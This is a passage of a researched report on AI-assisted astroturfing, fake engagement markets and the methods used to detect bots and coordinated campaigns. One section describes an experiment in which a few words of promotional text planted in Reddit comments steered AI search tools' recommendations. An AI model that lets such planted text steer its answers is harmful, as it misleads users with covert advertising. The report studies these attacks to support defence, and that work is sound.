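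The report names three trends across scams, spyware and political operations. One is that enforcement tends to displace operators without stopping them. Meta's main political example is Doppelganger, which it calls the most persistent covert influence operation from Russia it tracks. For years Doppelganger bought large numbers of advertisements, and the part of this campaign that Meta nicknamed "memes to nowhere" continued to target France and Germany in 2026 and expanded to Hungary before the election there. After years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger also started several smaller campaigns with different tactics, aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

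This change makes the number of operations a poor measure of the threat. If one large campaign splits into four small ones, the count goes up even if they post less in total. The smaller campaigns may still be harder for platforms to find, because each produces less activity.

Operators also increasingly hire freelancers and contractors in other countries, and they can buy accounts from specialised suppliers. This makes attribution harder, because an investigator who traces a network to a marketing firm may still not know who paid for it.

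The last trend Meta reports is that AI helps both influence operators and platforms. Operators use it to create personas that address diaspora communities in their own languages, and platforms use it to detect those personas. Meta argues that defenders can keep a lasting advantage if they share what they find, though it also warns that the advantage probably won't last indefinitely. Meta sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the more optimistic claim.

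### An operation aimed at Iran

In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that more than 50 inauthentic accounts on X had encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts dated from 2023 but did almost all of their posting from January 2025. When Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran in June 2025, the network posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show the strike, and urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates. Citizen Lab named the operation PRISONBREAK after this episode.

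Citizen Lab concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision. It had no internal documents, so it relied on the content and timing of the posts, some of which seemed to anticipate or closely follow Israeli military action, and on a comparison with other explanations. This evidence is less direct than the evidence against the Chinese user whose status reports OpenAI could read, but the attribution is more specific than many of OpenAI's attributions to "Russia" or "China", which name no institution.

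Most of PRISONBREAK's posts attracted little genuine engagement, although some had tens of thousands of views. The network used AI mainly for images and video, so it is good evidence that operators combine fake accounts with generated media during a war, but weak evidence about automated comments.

The published record probably overstates the share of operations that come from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI writes that its mission includes stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from misusing AI, and investigators who look hardest for one kind of operator tend to find more of them. The record also over-represents operators who were careless enough to describe their work to an American chatbot. A government or party that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports. Meta sees a wider range of operations because it looks for deceptive accounts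 regardless of what they post, and it has found networks from 81 countries. The political cases in its August report include some from France, Spain, Bulgaria, Israel and Ukraine.

The opinions an account expresses don't reliably show who runs it. OpenAI's 2025 report describes an operation from China that wrote posts on both sides of divisive American issues, and IntelEye's agents argued both for and against Netanyahu. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on AI-made personas that supported Donald Trump. Personas like these could belong to a candidate's allies, a foreign government, or someone who wants followers and advertising money. Identifying the operator requires evidence from outside the posts, such as payments, login records or the operator's instructions.

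## Who sells this, and what does it cost?

Most customers for fake engagement seem to want to sell something. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers for NATO StratCom COE bought engagement from commercial providers in 2025 and looked at what else the same accounts promoted. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material, although the political share has grown each year. The study is unusually direct evidence about this market because the researchers could count the engagement they received instead of relying on what sellers advertise.

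### What 252 euros bought

Between September and November 2025, the researchers registered 28 inauthentic accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts from them. They ordered engagement from ten providers and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views for €252. Including followers, they received more than 100,000 interactions, at about a quarter of a cent each. The study also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the exact cost of the engagement is uncertain, but ten cryptocurrency payments for the experiment came to about $230.

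The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement. They also collected the market prices of accounts and checked what the platforms had removed:

| Platform | Price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
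| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. But removing an account often left its likes and comments in place. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts but kept 70% of the engagement, while Bluesky deleted more than half and kept all of it. Removal can also come too late, because about three quarters of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, when it could still influence how a platform ranked a new post.

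Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret high account prices partly as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts harder to create. This fits VKontakte but not X, where accounts were cheap even though most soon disappeared. Buyers may pay less for accounts they expect to lose.

Reporting the accounts had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample of them, no platform removed more than a quarter, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok deleted the fake activity on the posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the other posts.

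The researchers used accounts they had bought for the test with advertisements. They paid €130 for ads that got 206,234 views, and €121 for 17,442 fake comments beneath them. Instagram ads received more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, while TikTok ads received none.

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced cryptocurrency addresses belonging to four of the ten providers. One provider, apparently Russian, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, and the other three between about $8,000 and $124,000. These amounts look more like the income of small businesses than of large companies, though they are minimums because a provider can use many addresses.

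### Did AI write the comments?

The experiment did not measure how many of the purchased comments a language model had written. The study's evidence on AI-written comments comes from Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection. Cyabra compared its data from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025 and found that older bots mostly repeated themselves and interacted with one another, while newer ones left relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. It also classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland as inauthentic.

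Cyabra's own analysts checked these results, and its detection system is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily test the findings. The results also cover different accounts from the ones the researchers hired. A provider that charges a fraction of a cent per interaction may still be using old-fashioned bots.

The researchers showed that a small team can automate publishing. They wrote prompts in a spreadsheet, GPT-4o turned these into posts, an image generator made pictures of the same invented person, and commercial scheduling software published the results. After set-up, nobody had to intervene. However, the system did not join other people's conversations.

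### Doublespeed's phone farm

Doublespeed, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, sells a more expensive service. It runs a phone farm, a large collection of real smartphones controlled by software, so each account appears to belong to someone with their own phone. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported in October 2025 that the company offers to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested $1 million. The company's profile on the a16z website, *Doublespeed*, claims that one person can now do what took a 30-person team and $40,000, at 10% of the cost.

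Doublespeed's plans cost between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale*, and the most expensive allows up to 3,000 posts. A customer who used all of them would pay $2.50 per post, about a thousand times what the NATO researchers paid per interaction. The services differ, because Doublespeed's customers pay for videos that strangers might watch, and the researchers paid for likes, comments and views on posts they had already made. One of Doublespeed's founders said on a podcast that a client got 4.7 million views in under a month from 15 accounts, but there is no public confirmation of this.

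A hacker who broke into Doublespeed's systems provided better evidence of what it does. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that the hacker could take control of more than 1,000 phones. Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram* reports that the hacker also shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts. About half were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. One persona, "Chloe Davis", had uploaded about 200 posts featuring an AI-generated woman with a massage roller.

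The hack of Doublespeed confirms that its phone farm exists and that clients use it for covert advertising. It revealed only hundreds of accounts, all on TikTok, although the company planned to expand to Instagram, Reddit and X. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, which describes a later break-in, reports that Doublespeed also uses AI to post comments, but the documented activity is mostly videos.

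### Product mentions on Reddit

Other companies sell recommendations inside Reddit threads. In 2024 a service called ReplyGuy advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit", according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. Reddit banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's maker had shown off, according to 80 Level's *AI Marketing Bots Try to Appear Human on Reddit*. Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit* describes a later video from Astral, a marketing start-up, in which AI agents browse Reddit and write promotional comments. The video shows that the software can post, but not that its comments stay up or lead to sales.

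Many sellers now want to influence chatbots as well as Reddit's users. AI search tools often cite Reddit, so a favourable comment there may end up in a chatbot's answer. Marketers call influencing these answers AI-engine optimisation. RedRover offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" for this purpose, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

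The method has worked in an experiment. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University added promotional text to copies of Reddit comments and gave the copies to AI research tools. As few as 13 words could change a tool's answer. When they added a sentence praising a Mexican restaurant near Austin, the tool recommended the restaurant and linked to the thread. The researchers worked in a closed test environment to avoid polluting the live site, so they did not have to get a comment past Reddit's moderators.

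If this works on the live site, one well-placed comment could be enough, so the number of accounts would matter less. A seller wouldn't need to create apparent consensus or persuade any human reader.

The best-documented case involves r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. In May 2026 its moderators stopped accepting standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (compounds taken for muscle growth, weight loss and other purposes). They said that companies were using the forum to influence AI search. According to the moderators, somebody asks a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype, many real users answer, and accounts working for a brand then mention it in the popular thread. Sellers first "warm up" such accounts by posting about unrelated subjects for a while.

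The moderators know their forum well, but they mostly relied on recognising patterns. One moderator believed that the makers of an app for tracking peptide doses had posed as a user seeking advice about cholesterol, used bots to add comments, and then posted a link to the app. Some campaigns also pay real people to post, so it's unclear how much of the activity involves language models.

Deleting posts doesn't necessarily put sellers out of business. One seller told Bloomberg that she has to "keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals" so that chatbots still have something to cite when Reddit deletes older posts, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

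### "Trolling Stone"

Some firms and freelancers sell complete campaigns, although IntelEye denies being one of them. OpenAI found that a user connected to Rybar asked ChatGPT to draw up commercial plans for covert interference in Africa, but these plans don't show that anyone bought the service.

The operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone" concerned a private individual, Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom news reports described as a cult leader. After police in Argentina arrested him, ChatGPT users generated articles and comments that defended him or attacked the country's legal system. The users were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI connected the Pakistani users to a for-hire actor but did not say who paid. Some of the Russian-speaking users also wrote promotional material for women's groups that mentioned shamanism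 and yoga, which might connect them to Rudnev's movement, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

The operators set up Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They filled the Pages with general news, added translated articles about Rudnev, and had other accounts comment on those articles. As in the Mother-Child network, most of the comments therefore appeared under the operation's own material.

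The main exception gave the operation its name. Rolling Stone's Argentine edition had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", so the accounts commented on its Facebook and Instagram posts about music to complain about its journalism. On a post about the musician Santiago Motorizado, someone answered one of these complaints with "eh????". The comments were fluent, but they stood out because they had nothing to do with the post.

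The Pakistani user pasted instructions into ChatGPT requiring 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Another set explained how to make the accounts look convincing. Even so, the Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten likes, comments or shares per post. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because some of the articles appeared in regional Argentine news outlets. It could not establish how the outlets came to accept them.

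### Visible activity and real demand

Clients buy engagement hoping it will attract real customers or supporters. It's usually hard to check whether it does, but cryptocurrency markets provide partial evidence because anyone can see how many owners a coin has. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) studied 996,834 coins on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin in seconds. The coins came from 50,895 digital wallets that had each launched at least 15 coins.

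Long and Huang grouped the wallets by how fast they launched coins and how they described them. Coins from the group that relied most on stock promotional phrases, such as "Welcome to the future of", were the most likely to get a reply:

| Group of creators | Coins with at least one reply | Coins that qualified for an exchange listing |
|---|---|---|
| Stock promotional phrases | 71.6% | 1.10% |
| Varied descriptions | 69.7% | 1.46% |
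| Very fast launches | 64.9% | 3.24% |
| Slower launches, often without descriptions | 60.4% | 2.29% |

The coins with stock phrases were also the least likely to qualify for a listing, and fewer people held large shares of them than of the coins with varied descriptions, so more replies did not mean wider investment. The connection between stock phrases and replies is weak, and it disappeared when the researchers accounted for launch month, description length and whether the coin had an image. People use such phrases too, so the study can't show which descriptions a language model wrote. It also doesn't establish whether the replies were genuine.

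Bots can also make hostility look more widespread than it is. After the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in 2025, bots wrote about half of the posts on X calling for a boycott, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Gen AI Tools Lower Cost and Increase Frequency of Bot Attacks*. The Journal also reported that bots amplified attacks on Amazon and McDonald's over changes to their diversity policies.

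These figures come from companies that sell bot detection, which get more business if brands worry about bots. A company facing a boycott may also be glad to hear that many of its critics aren't real. The detection firms look for signs such as duplicate messages, posting around the clock and AI-generated profile pictures. None of these shows that a language model wrote a post, and duplicates suggest simple copying. A few busy bots can produce half the posts while making up far fewer than half the participants, and the figure doesn't measure how many real customers stayed away because of the bots.

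### The cost of 1,000 accounts

An operator with 1,000 accounts, each posting 20 short comments a day (the quota in "Trolling Stone"), would post 20,000 comments a day, or 600,000 in a 30-day month.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. If the model reads 500 tokens for each comment (the post, some replies and the instructions) and writes 50, it handles 11 million tokens a day and 330 million a month. The table compares this with the account prices that the NATO researchers found. The last column gives the average price per million tokens at which a month of text would cost as much as the accounts:

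| Platform | Price of 1,000 accounts | Break-even price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €8 | €0.02 |
| X | €13 | €0.04 |
| YouTube | €67 | €0.20 |
| TikTok | €72 | €0.22 |
| Facebook | €86 | €0.26 |
| Bluesky | €116 | €0.35 |
| VKontakte | €715 | €2.17 |

At an illustrative price of €1 per million tokens, the text would cost €330 a month, more than the accounts would cost on any platform except VKontakte. Even if the operator replaced all 1,000 X accounts every week, the five sets needed for a month would cost only €65. A small open-weight model could make the text cheaper, while a model that reasons at length before answering would use many more tokens.

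The cheapest accounts may be banned if they post 20 comments a day, and accounts with a believable history take time or money to prepare. The operator might also need phones and internet connections that make the accounts look unrelated. The NATO researchers did not collect prices for Reddit accounts.

Text and X accounts together would cost about €395 a month in this example, or less than a tenth of a cent per comment. Ready-made comments cost about 0.7 euro cents each in the NATO advertising test, so 600,000 would cost roughly €4,200. Broadband for America paid $0.50 per comment in 2017, and at that rate 600,000 would cost $300,000.

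Staff would probably be the largest expense. A former Internet Research Agency worker reported pay of $700 a month, and one employee at that rate would cost more than the text and the X accounts combined. "Trolling Stone" needed people in several countries.

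## How can model-written comments and accounts be detected?

OpenAI could connect comments to Rybar because it could see what a user had typed into ChatGPT. Investigators without chat logs have to rely on what appears on the platform: the text of the comments, the behaviour of each account, and signs of coordination between accounts.

A comment's text may show that a model wrote it, but many people use models to word their own opinions. An account's behaviour may show that software runs it. Only coordination between accounts bears directly on astroturfing, and even then the investigator has to show that somebody was secretly directing them.

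### Why short comments are hard to classify

A text detector gives each passage a score and labels it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors base the score on how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A single predictable word is weak evidence, but over several hundred words, chance variation averages out and a small difference between people and models becomes visible.

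Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how much text such a detector needs. They count length in tokens. If scores for human and machine text vary equally around their averages, the required number of tokens is:

n = (1/ρ) × ((a + b) × σ / d)²

Here d is the average difference per token between machine and human text, and σ is how much individual tokens vary. The value of a rises if the user wants fewer false alarms, and b rises if the user wants fewer misses. The correction ρ, at most 1, allows for neighbouring words being related. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the length of text required. In one simulated case, a detector needed about 300 tokens, or more than 200 words, to catch 80% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text.

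Janga and Zhan also tested three real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, using two small open-weight models to write the machine versions. The best detector was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related models. The middle column below shows how much machine text it caught when the researchers set a separate threshold for each length, aiming to flag 5% of human passages. The last column shows what happened to human passages when they used the threshold for 200 tokens at every length:

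| Length in tokens | Machine passages caught | Human passages wrongly flagged with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Suppose a thread has 1,000 comments of about 40 words (roughly 50 tokens) each, and a model wrote 100 of them. With the right threshold, Binoculars would flag about 22 of the 100 and about 45 of the 900 human comments, so about two thirds of the flagged comments would come from people.

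False alarms are also more common for some types of text and some writers than for others. At 50 tokens, another detector in the study flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human news passages. Janga and Zhan cite earlier research in which detectors often mistook non-native English speakers' writing for machine text. This is a serious problem in political threads, where immigrants and foreigners already face accusations of being bots.

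Newer detectors may do better. *READER* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on passages shorter than 150 tokens. But 150 tokens is over 100 words, which is long for a comment, and even 90% accuracy would cause many false accusations in a mostly human thread. If the detector correctly classified 90% of the model-written comments and 90% of the human ones in the example above, it would flag 90 model-written comments and 90 human ones.

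### Detectors trained on one kind of text

Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human-written and machine-written text. They learn whatever features distinguish the two sets, which may be common to language models in general or specific to one model writing one kind of text.

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained separate detectors for each of 168 combinations of seven models, six ways of prompting and four kinds of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on the combination they were trained on. But those trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles, where guessing would be 50% accurate. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models also did poorly on text from Llama.

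Xia and colleagues tested whether 80 features of the writing could explain these failures. How well detectors performed on text from an unfamiliar model was moderately related to differences in how often the texts used the past tense or the word "it". No single feature reliably explained the failures on unfamiliar kinds of text, so there is probably no simple fix.

Social media posts differ even more from abstracts and news, so Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built training data that resembles what a covert operation might post. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. One model wrote a short description of each user based on some of their old conversations. Two others, one small and one large, then imitated the user in threads the user had answered.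 This produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so no modern model could have written the human half of those pairs. The Telegram messages run up to April 2025, so automated accounts, including ones that use modern models, may have written some of the supposedly human messages.

The researchers then tested their detectors on accounts from "fox8", a real botnet (a network of automated accounts) that Yang and Menczer (2023) describe in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random machine message above a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

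| Detector | Single messages, own setting | Single messages, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trokhymovych and colleagues' detector (mBERT version) | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Detector trained on reworded social media posts | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| OSM-Det, an earlier detector for social media text | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |

All three did very well on familiar data but much worse on single messages from fox8. The new training data helped, but a score of 0.720 is still too low for judging individual comments.

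Judging whole accounts worked far better. The researchers averaged the scores of all an account's messages, so errors on individual messages partly cancelled out, as they do over a long passage. Twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. The accounts in the Zurich team's Reddit experiment posted about 46 comments each, so there would have been plenty to average.

The near-perfect result probably overstates how well the method would work today. The fox8 data come from 2023, when models wrote less convincingly, and the accounts had already revealed themselves as bots, so they were unusually easy to spot. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' own data, the larger model's messages were harder to detect than the smaller one's, and all the detectors did worse when the model was given examples of the user's replies in similar threads. The detectors were also much weaker in Chinese than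 in the other 16 languages. The researchers say platforms should not use these detectors to ban accounts automatically, because the detectors can misclassify real people as bots.

### How researchers found fox8

Yang and Menczer found the botnet because its operator had posted ChatGPT's error messages. At the time, ChatGPT often described itself "as an AI language model" when it declined a request. The researchers searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

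The researchers checked 100 of these accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting ChatGPT or sharing such quotes. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news, which gave the botnet its name. The researchers then found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of the three.

The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency and the three websites. They used stolen selfies and averaged 74 followers and about 150 tweets. They mixed original posts, replies and retweets, so each account looked fairly ordinary by itself. Botometer, a widely used tool that examines more than 1,000 features of an account, rated almost all of them as human. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots with cruder behavior.

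Yang and Menczer also tried averaging the scores from a text classifier that OpenAI later withdrew. This worked fairly well on equal numbers of fox8 bots and human accounts, but the same threshold labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some had high scores because they had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave even "thank you" and "amen" fairly high scores.

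Error messages are strong evidence when they appear, but they expose only operators who post a model's output without checking it. They also overrepresent harmful requests. About 81% of the 1,205 tweets containing these messages were refusals to write harmful content, but a harmless request would rarely have produced a refusal. Yang and Menczer thought the fox8 botnet was probably "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but this method can't show how many operators check the output before posting it.

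### What an account's behaviour can show

Older bot detectors looked for accounts that posted too often, repeated themselves or had sparse profiles. Language models make several of these signs less reliable. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that bots can now adapt their writing and behaviour, while conventional detectors rely on these patterns staying stable.

However, models can't change an account's history. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that a detector using only an account's history did about as well as one that also used its text. Its performance held up when the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones.

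An account's history is even weaker evidence if the account has changed hands. Most accounts in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old, and operators can buy old accounts. Meta thinks the accounts stockpiled in Pakistan were meant to age before use.

A change in an account's owner or purpose may show in its behaviour. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (March 2026), Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues tested whether they could detect manipulation from changes in an account's behaviour. Their program writes each account's activity as a string of symbols, with "T" for a new post, "r" for a repost, "p" for a reply and other marks for pauses. A second string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags or images. The program cuts the strings into segments, measures how much the segments differ, and compares the pattern with those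 of known accounts.

People tended to change moderately from one segment to the next. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly. The fox8 accounts varied their actions about as much as people did, but the kind of content they posted changed more.

Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their method with simpler tests for coordination on fox8 and on 32 older influence operations from Twitter. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of the campaign's accounts that are found. A perfect score is 1.

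| Method | fox8 | 32 older operations, average |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Activity at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Reposting the same tweets | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The simple tests for shared timing and reposts found nearly every fox8 account, although Botometer had missed almost all of them. On the older operations, which used a wider range of tactics, looking for changes in behaviour worked best on average. This method was less accurate than Botometer at finding ordinary bots, scoring 0.86 to Botometer's 0.92, but it used only 20 features.

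These scores come from a favourable test, in which the researchers classified each account by comparing it with the others in the same dataset, whose labels the program already had. The test therefore shows that the method can find the remaining members of a known campaign, but not that it can discover a new one. The human accounts in the fox8 data also came from older collections, with tweets from years before the bots were active, which could make the two groups easier to tell apart. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard bot tests often overstate accuracy because they pick human accounts at random, and recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often.

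### Building a network from shared actions

Researchers look for coordination by counting how often each pair of accounts does the same thing within a short time, such as posting the same link, reposting the same message or replying to the same target. They then build a network in which accounts with many matches have strong ties, and look for groups with unusually strong ties to one another.

The count has to allow for how much each account posts, because two busy news channels will often cover the same story at the same time. One common correction divides the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post totals. Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 40 matches would score 0.04 (40 divided by 1,000). Two small accounts with 50 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.4, ten times as high.

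The fox8 network stood out in this kind of analysis. Each bot followed about 13 others in the network on average. Two bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two other accounts that had mentioned AI language models.

Language models make it easy to avoid identical wording, but a campaign's accounts still have to promote the same things, which can leave traces in whom they reply to, what they boost and when they are active. Real supporters can leave the same traces. For example, fans of a football club may all share one video within minutes of a goal. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls it essential to distinguish deliberate coordination from behaviour that emerges without a plan. A strong tie between two accounts is not enough to make that distinction.

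### Planting fake campaigns in real data

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a platform belong to a campaign, so they can't count the ones a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis got around this in *TeleTwin* (October 2026) by creating campaigns themselves. They copied data from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added invented channels to the copy without posting anything on Telegram.

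Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story, such as a made-up relief group diverting aid. The researchers varied the wording, language and timing, and tested five detectors. The scores have the same meaning as those for Trokhymovych and colleagues' detector, except that they concern channels instead of messages:

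| What the detector looks for | Best result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 on copied posts | 0.36–0.53 on reworded posts |
| The same links | 1.00 on campaigns that shared a link | no useful signal without one |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 on synchronised campaigns | 0.42–0.54 on campaigns spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 on most reworded campaigns | 0.63 on the smallest campaign |
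| Similar meaning, across languages | 1.00 on campaigns with four posts a day | 0.87–0.94 on campaigns with one post a day |

The detector that compared the meaning of posts was clearly the best. It matched a Russian post with an English post that made the same claim, which is useful against operations that translate one message for several audiences.

The detector would have been little use to an analyst on the quiet campaigns, despite its scores of 0.87 and 0.94. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. For the harder of the two quiet campaigns, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the invented channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With 10 invented channels and up to 195 real ones, that is 8 correct flags and about 30 wrong ones.

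The detector wrongly flagged some groups of channels more often than others. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 29% of those that compile open-source reports and 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. Channels that relay reports from the same news agencies resemble a campaign because they repeat one another. A platform that acted on such flags without checking them would silence some political groups more than others.

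Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. Every detector failed, because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as the real ones and the campaign no longer stood out. The result is partly a reason to be cautious about simulations, but detection on real platforms may also get harder as more ordinary users write with the same few models.

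The test covers broadcast channels, not accounts that leave short comments under other people's posts. The invented channels were also new, while real operations may use older accounts and adapt when platforms remove them. Still, because the researchers knew every member of each campaign, they could measure both what the detectors found and what the detectors missed.

### How good is Meta's detection?

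Meta concluded in its August 2026 report that behavioural detection methods "remain effective" against influence operations that use AI. Meta says it found the networks in the report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which it considers hard for operators to hide completely. Every one of those networks used some generative AI, so convincing text and pictures didn't prevent Meta from detecting them.

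Meta has good reason to prefer behavioural evidence. A dormant account has no posts for a text detector to examine, and a post designed only to attract likes may look like any other. Meta can also see technical information that outsiders can't.

Meta's evidence shows that behavioural detection can catch operations that use AI, but not what share of them it catches, because Meta can judge its methods only by the networks it found. A report of ten removed networks would look much the same whether ten existed or a hundred. The networks that escaped may also be the ones that hid their behaviour best.

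A better test is to measure how many fake accounts a platform removes from a list that researchers already have. The NATO researchers who bought engagement in 2025 had such a list, and after five weeks Facebook and Instagram had each removed fewer than half of the listed accounts on its platform. Those accounts mostly did commercial work, so Meta may be better at finding political networks, which it investigates more closely. Reddit says it had identified most of the Zurich team's accounts before the researchers came forward. These results suggest that platforms both catch and miss a substantial share of fake accounts.

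### What outside researchers lost

Yang and Menczer could find the fox8 botnet because Twitter let researchers search old tweets and download lists of followers. By the time they published, Twitter had suspended free access to this data. They warned that researchers might no longer be able to repeat their analysis or find new botnets powered by language models.

Researchers lost platform-wide search, follower lists and random samples of accounts at the same time. Search had turned up the error messages, and follower lists had revealed the network. A random sample had shown that the text classifier flagged hundreds of accounts that apparently belonged to real people. Without such samples, outsiders can't properly check a detector's false alarms or use its output to estimate prevalence.

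Some recent studies rely on old or hand-collected data. Trokhymovych and colleagues used an archive of Reddit posts that ends in 2018 and exported their Telegram chats by hand. They ran their independent test on the fox8 botnet, which had been discovered three years earlier. Ariyarathne and colleagues also used data from before Twitter became X. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could still collect public channels through Telegram's official interface, but Telegram publishes no data on accounts it has removed.

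Meta still lets qualified researchers study data from networks it has removed, through an archive in its Meta Content Library. This helps them learn how those operations worked and check some of Meta's conclusions. However, the archive contains only networks that Meta caught, so researchers can't use it to look for the ones Meta missed, and a detector trained on it will learn to recognise the kinds of operation that Meta already finds.

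## How much of online discussion is it?

Estimates of how much online discussion is fake or machine-made range from about 1% to more than half. They differ mainly because they cover different things in different places and rely on tools with different errors. Nobody has measured the share of all comments that come from covert campaigns, but several related measurements limit what it could be.

### Four things a "bot" figure may refer to

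People use "bots" loosely for AI-written text, automated accounts, inauthentic accounts and coordinated campaigns. These overlap, but each can be common where the others are rare:

| Example | AI-written text | Automated accounts | Inauthentic accounts | Coordinated campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job seeker who has a chatbot reword a LinkedIn post | yes | no | no | no |
| Weibo's CommentRobot | yes | yes | no | no |
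| Civil servants who pose as private citizens on orders | no | no | yes | yes |
| Emigrants who paste a shared slogan from their own accounts | no | no | no | yes |
| The commenting accounts in the Mother-Child network | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag the job seeker, who deceives nobody, and miss the civil servants. Counting automated accounts would miss them too. Schoch and colleagues cite evidence that such accounts make up only a small part of modern astroturfing campaigns.

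Estimates also depend on whether they count accounts or posts. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that, in posts on X about the 2024 US election, roughly 3% of the accounts spreading text were responsible for 80% of the AI-written text.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The share of comments that a detector flags isn't the share that a model wrote. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written comments that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human comments that it leaves unflagged. Anyone who knows both can correct the estimate:

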